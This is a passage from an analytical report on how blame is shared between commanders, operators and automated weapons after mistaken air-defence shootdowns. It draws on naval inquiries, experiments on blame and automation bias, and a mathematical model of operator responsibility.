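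The investigators still found the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent". They said he could have understood and addressed the problems with his equipment and crew, but that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. He lost his command a little over a month later. The navy says it took action against others as well but has not published their names or penalties. It also discovered that the fault in the identification software affected other ships, and has spent over $55 million correcting defects in Aegis since the shooting.

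The same carrier lost two more F/A-18s in 2025, neither to air defences. One fell overboard from the hangar when its brakes failed as the ship turned sharply, and the other was lost when a cable that stops landing aircraft gave way.

The navy judged the captain of the Gettysburg, whose mistake killed nobody, much more severely than the captain of the Vincennes, whose mistake killed 290 people. This was partly because the investigators used different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. The later investigators judged the Gettysburg captain's decision against "the totality of information available", including what he could have found out.

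Rogers's decision was also wrong by the later standard, because his own ship's computers held the correct altitude. The captain of the Gettysburg might have escaped blame by Fogarty's standard, since he believed that a missile was coming and nobody gave him a good reason to think otherwise. The later standard seems better for a navy that wants its captains to know when their equipment is unreliable. It can be unfair in a particular case, though, because a captain may have no realistic chance of getting information in time, even if it is available somewhere on his ship. The navy may also find it easier to criticise a captain for destroying one of its own jets than for destroying an airliner from a hostile country.

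### Moral crumple zones

The front of a car is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used this as a metaphor for what can happen to people who work with automated systems. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to the failure takes the blame, even if he had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes.

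Devitt lists this among the risks for soldiers who work with AI. She calls good soldiers in impossible positions "cooked apples", to distinguish them from bad apples, who choose to do wrong. A case counts as a crumple zone only if the officer lacked the knowledge or control that fair blame requires but still took most of the blame, while people with more control over the system took little.

The Vincennes case partly fits this description. The inquiry praised the computer and attributed the disaster mainly to the crew's errors, although it found weaknesses in the displays. But it also excused the crew, and its recommendations ended nobody's career. The official account shifted much of the blame to Iran.

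In the Patriot cases, by contrast, the reports moved blame away from the crews. The British board excused the operators who had fired, and instead criticised the criteria, the rules and the training. The Defense Science Board criticised the amount of autonomy in the system. At Lohatla, the ministry also blamed a broken part rather than the gun's crew.

The result of the Tehran trial comes closest, because the man in charge of the launcher received by far the longest sentence and no senior official went to prison. But he had more control than Elish's typical operator, and he broke a rule that could have prevented the launch. The verdict mostly protected his superiors. The missile system's designers needed little protection, because the crew had misaligned the system. The trial looks more like an old-fashioned case of blaming a subordinate than a case about automation.

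The Gettysburg is the hardest case to classify. It sounds like a crumple zone, because the captain bore the most visible penalty for a decision that faulty software had helped to cause, and captains of other ships with the same software were luckier. But the navy also reported the software fault, paid to correct it, and criticised training across the whole group. The captain's job included knowing whether his identification equipment worked. If he had asked about it and his crew had hidden the fault, the penalty would look unfair, but if he had not asked, he deserved much of it. Because the navy has kept the other penalties secret, outsiders cannot tell whether he took more than his share.

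Elish's idea describes a real danger, but none of these cases is a clear example of it. Armed forces sometimes have reasons to protect the nearest human. For instance, other crews will hesitate to defend themselves if they expect a court martial for an honest mistake. A company whose product has failed has no such reason to protect a customer.

### How often did the machine fire by itself?

| Case | Deaths | How the weapon came to fire | Penalty or payment |
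|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Captain's order | No discipline; the US paid families |
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Crew's decision | Inquiry named no culprit |
| F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Automatic, after an order "to ready" | Apparently no court martial |
| South African gun, 2007 | 9 | Mechanical failure | Ministry pointed to the manufacturer |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 176 | Operator's decision, without permission | Ten prison sentences; Iran offered payments |
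| F/A-18, 2024 | 0 | Captain's order | Captain lost his command; other penalties secret |

In four of the six cases, which account for 468 of the 478 deaths, a person decided to fire because of what a machine showed or what colleagues said it showed. Only the F/A-18 in 2003 was shot down by automatic fire, and an officer's order triggered that fire. The Phalanx that killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima in 1989 is not a second example, because it was firing at the remains of a target drone.

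The computer's role in the error differed from case to case. The Patriot's computer put the wrong label on the Tornado. On the Vincennes, the computer's measurements were right, but people misreported them. The Tor showed a false direction because its crew had set it up badly, and the Gettysburg's identification system failed to supply a fact that would have stopped the captain. A human approved all four shootings, so a rule requiring human approval for every shot would not have prevented them.

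These accidents do not show that automatic fire is safer. Six well-known cases are not a random sample, and crews seldom leave their weapons in automatic mode when friendly or civilian aircraft are around. Suppose that air defences spend 1% of their time in automatic mode and that one in five mistaken shootings happens in that mode. Mistaken shootings would then be about 25 times as frequent per hour in automatic mode as when people make the decision. Some of that difference would come from the circumstances, because crews switch to automatic when they expect an attack, and people also make more mistakes then. To separate the effect of the mode from that of the circumstances, a navy would need to know how many hours its ships had spent in each mode and what had been flying nearby.

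## How do people share out blame between a commander and a computer?

The inquiries excused some officers and punished others for similar mistakes, but the cases differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell why. An experimenter can give hundreds of people the same story and change only one detail, such as whether a pilot or a computer decides to fire. Other experiments show what operators do when a machine gives them bad advice, which helps in judging whether they deserve the blame they get.

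### A pilot, a drone and a child

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, borrows a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on them, but the blast could kill a child. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI program makes the final decision and either launches the missile or cancels the strike. In the first study, 720 people each read one version, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and gave a blame score from 0 to 100.

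Most participants accepted either decision, but 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. For the machines, 20% thought cancelling was wrong and 28% thought launching was wrong. The blame scores followed the same pattern. After correction for average differences between the agents and between the decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less. This is a small effect on a 100-point scale.

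In two further studies, with about 550 participants each, Malle and colleagues asked people beforehand what the agent should do. At least 80% wanted a launch, whether a pilot or a machine was deciding, so the difference in blame probably doesn't arise because people think the pilot has a stronger duty to launch. The researchers suspect that people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, so that he has his commanders' approval if he launches but defies them if he cancels. A machine seems more independent, so the commanders' approval makes less difference to how people judge it.

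To check this, they told some participants that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also removed the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, and no longer found a reliable difference between the drone and the pilot. The explanation is plausible but needs more evidence.

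If this is right, people will readily excuse a sailor who lets an approved shot go ahead, and will be harder on one who stops it and turns out to be wrong. That would give the sailor at the console in the strait an incentive to let shots go ahead, even though the sailor's only job was to stop bad ones.

The researchers also excluded everyone who refused to treat the machine as a moral agent. In the first study, they excluded 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of the people excluded gave the machine little or no blame. The scores therefore come only from people who accepted that a machine could make a moral decision. Many of the passengers' relatives might think it absurd to blame a gun at all.

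Malle and colleagues compared one decision-maker with another but did not ask how much blame the commanders deserved. Kneer and Christen (2024) came closer to that question in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. They gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible and partly excused the humans who worked with it.

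This is the reverse of the moral crumple zone, where the nearest human takes blame that belongs elsewhere. After the same accident, people may blame the admiral less if they hear that "the AI did it", and may blame a sailor for everything if they hear only that he failed to press a button.

### From blame to desert

Kneer and Christen's participants may have been wrong to excuse the humans. They may have assumed that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, but blaming a weapon does not make its commander any less guilty. A survey of how people assign blame does not show who is guilty, just as finding that jurors gave ugly defendants longer sentences would not show that ugly people are guiltier.

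They may also have had a better reason to excuse the commander, perhaps that he could not have known what the weapon would do. If so, they were right to excuse him at least partly, but the reason would be his ignorance. An inquiry into a real shooting would have to find out whether he was ignorant, whereas an experimenter can specify this in the story.

Surveys are also a poor guide when people want somebody punished for harm that has no obvious culprit. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* argues that this desire cannot justify punishment when a robot caused the harm. It uses a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining why people would hold it whether or not it was true. For example, anger at wrongdoers may have helped early human groups discourage cheating. If so, people would probably feel some of that anger even after a blameless accident, and it would not be evidence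 that anyone had done wrong.

The same explanation may also cast doubt on our anger at murderers, but the conclusion about robots does not depend on whether it does. Punishing a captain who did nothing wrong is unjust even if every relative of the passengers wants it. The paper recommends that people take responsibility for their retributive feelings, as they might for an unconscious prejudice.

Surveys can predict what a jury or a parliament is likely to do. If the public tends to excuse commanders whose weapons seem to act by themselves, a government has a reason to decide before an accident who is responsible for each part of the system.

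### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against better evidence, which psychologists call an error of commission. They also count errors of omission, in which somebody overlooks a problem because the machine has raised no alarm. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment in which people watched gauges while doing a second task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect automated instructions even though they could have checked the gauges.

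The experiment most relevant to air defence is in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as tail shape, and practised on five pictures. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, an AI or human analyst offered advice, and participants could change their minds. This adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

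Participants changed 23% of their answers. How often they did so on an AI's advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. According to Horowitz and Kahn's model, people with the least background in AI changed about 20% of their answers, people in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. The researchers think that people with no background distrust AI, people with a little overestimate it, and only those with a lot know when to question it.

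But changing an answer is not always a mistake, and these figures include good advice as well as bad. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice pictures right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. If you are practically guessing, it is sensible to follow a well-tested system that disagrees with you. The curve is therefore a better measure of how much people rely on AI than of how often they ignore better evidence.

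Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked more directly for bias. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They used only the easier pictures, where anyone could check the advice against a guide. The cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the survey group did so in 9.0%. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates for trials where the AI was wrong were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the survey group.

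If a ship's computer wrongly labelled a harmless aircraft as hostile once a month, an operator who followed wrong labels at the cadets' rate would approve a mistaken shot about once a year. At the public's rate, he would approve one about every five and a half months.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up, while the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets also got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public. Adjusting for practice scores should remove most of the effect of that difference, but it cannot show whether the cadets learned their caution at West Point or already had it when they arrived.

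The study also reports that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% to 45% of trials, and treats this as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably misleading. The researchers say they looked at AI advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis covers 516 pieces of advice, and the cadets should have received about 520 in total on the easier pictures. It seems to include nearly all of them, so many of the supposed rejections would come from cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

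Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A sailor supervising an automated gun is there to catch its rare mistakes, but after it has labelled 1,000 contacts correctly, he has little reason to study the next one.

An operator may also follow a machine because the alternative is useless. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight outside the military, only 44 of the participants' 2,800 decisions were for an option that could not resolve the situation. The paper calls this kind of choice a pseudo-choice and adds that it would be unreasonable to hold the human morally responsible if an AI narrowed the options to one suitable action and one unsuitable one. A sailor would be in a similar position if he could spare a doubtful contact only by shutting down every weapon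 on the ship during a missile attack. In the strait, no missile was in sight, so halting the gun was a real alternative.

### The moral buffer

Cummings, an engineer, thinks computers can affect people's feelings about causing harm as well as their judgement. She calls a computer interface a "moral buffer" if it lets people distance themselves from what they are doing. Part of this distance is physical. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. According to Cummings, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% when he was elsewhere and out of contact.

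The rest of the distance comes from the illusion that the computer is deciding, an illusion Friedman and Kahn had warned about. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a program that predicts whether treating a hospital patient would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but a doctor who has seen it make many good predictions may come to feel that the computer decided to turn off the life support. Knowing how computers work does not seem to prevent this. Cummings also cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors.

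She argues that designers of weapons should avoid making this worse, and criticises a missile-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog.

The moral buffer is a hypothesis, and Milgram's experiment gives it only limited support because his volunteers took orders from a man in the room. Physical distance also explains little about the accidents with air defences. The crew that shot down the Tornado killed two British airmen because they thought they were firing at a missile, not because a screen had weakened their scruples. The feeling that the machine has taken charge is more relevant, since a sailor who has it may not bother to check.

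A navy might reduce its operators' errors by telling them that they will have to explain their decisions. Cummings describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people flew a simulated aircraft with automated help, and some had to justify their strategies and results. Those people made fewer errors of both omission and commission, and performed better overall. However, the warning will help only operators who have time to make a decision.

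### Acting under orders

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues have tried to measure a related feeling, the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), volunteers worked in pairs. One could earn a small sum by pressing a key that gave her partner a painful shock or took some of her partner's money. In some rounds she chose freely, and in others the experimenter told her what to do.

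A tone sounded shortly after each key press, and the volunteer estimated how long the delay was. People usually judge such delays to be shorter after a voluntary movement than after one that somebody else causes, for instance by pushing their finger down. The volunteers judged the delay to be longer under orders than when they chose for themselves. This suggests that obeying made the action feel a little less like their own.

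In 2020 Caspar and colleagues published a similar study of people in the armed forces, including privates and junior and senior officer cadets. Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to weaken people's sense of agency even when they could choose freely, but trained officers had a stronger sense of agency. Officer training may have taught them to feel responsible. But the study compared different people instead of following the same people through training, so those who became senior cadets may have been different from the start.

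Neither experiment put a computer between the person and the harm, so it is a guess that a gun in automatic mode would weaken the sense of agency in the same way. A weak sense of agency is not an excuse by itself. A soldier who shoots a prisoner on command may feel like a bystander, but he still pulled the trigger, and he could have refused. The finding is more useful to the officer who gives the orders, because it suggests that people who obey her may stop paying attention to what they are doing.

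### Measuring the operator's share

Two engineers have proposed a way to calculate how much an operator contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the share of the uncertainty in the outcome that the automation does not account for. In a simple system with one operator, the formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

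Here Y is the machine's advice and Z is what finally happens. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum covers every possible outcome z, and p(z) is the probability of z. If firing and holding fire are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know the machine's advice. The score runs from 0, if the advice fully determines the outcome, to 1, if the outcome is independent of the advice.

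Suppose a computer advises a sailor to fire half the time and to hold fire half the time. If he always follows the advice, anyone who knows it also knows what will happen. No uncertainty remains, and he scores 0. Now suppose he departs from the advice at random in 10% of cases. Firing and holding fire are still equally common overall, so H(Z) is still 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

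His score is therefore about 0.47, although he follows the advice nine times out of ten. The formula gives odd results for some other sailors.

| What the sailor does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 0 |
| Departs from it at random in 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

The score measures how much the outcome varies independently of the computer, but blame depends on why the sailor acted and what he knew. The sailor who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, although his behaviour is appalling. The sailor who departs from the advice at random scores 0.47 and is nearly as reckless. He would get the same score if he overruled the computer equally often because he had seen civilian markings through binoculars. A sailor who scores 0 may have checked every contact carefully and agreed with the computer each time,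 or he may have pressed the button without looking.

Douer and Meyer's measure captures only one kind of causal influence. If a weapon cannot fire until a sailor presses a button, each shot depends on him, even if he always follows the computer's advice and so scores 0 on the measure. Douer and Meyer are interested in his average contribution over many future cases, which helps engineers compare designs. They do not claim to measure moral or legal responsibility, and they warn that false claims about human control can expose operators to unfair liability.

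They apply the formula to a weapon that sorts contacts into targets and harmless objects. They assume the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and has some information of his own. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as he is (sensitivity is the ability to tell the two kinds of contact apart), his score falls below 0.2. If it is three times as sensitive, his score is close to 0, because he does best by nearly always following its advice. His score is higher if he and the designers want different things. For example, an operator who cares much more about sparing airliners than the designers did will overrule even a very sensitive machine fairly often.

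Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that he contributes much. This is persuasive, since a navy that buys a much better classifier and keeps the approval button has probably reduced the operator's influence, even though his formal role is the same. Their model also gives the same score to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, because it leaves out time. That would be a serious omission in the strait, where the gun could not have fired until the sailor acted in manual mode, but could have in automatic mode.

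The sailor in the strait would score about 0 if he never intervened. The formula compares the operator with the automation, and it counts the captain's decision to switch the gun on, the criteria that the staff ashore chose, and the programmers' software as part of the automation. The sailor's low score therefore does not mean that the gun was responsible for everything else.
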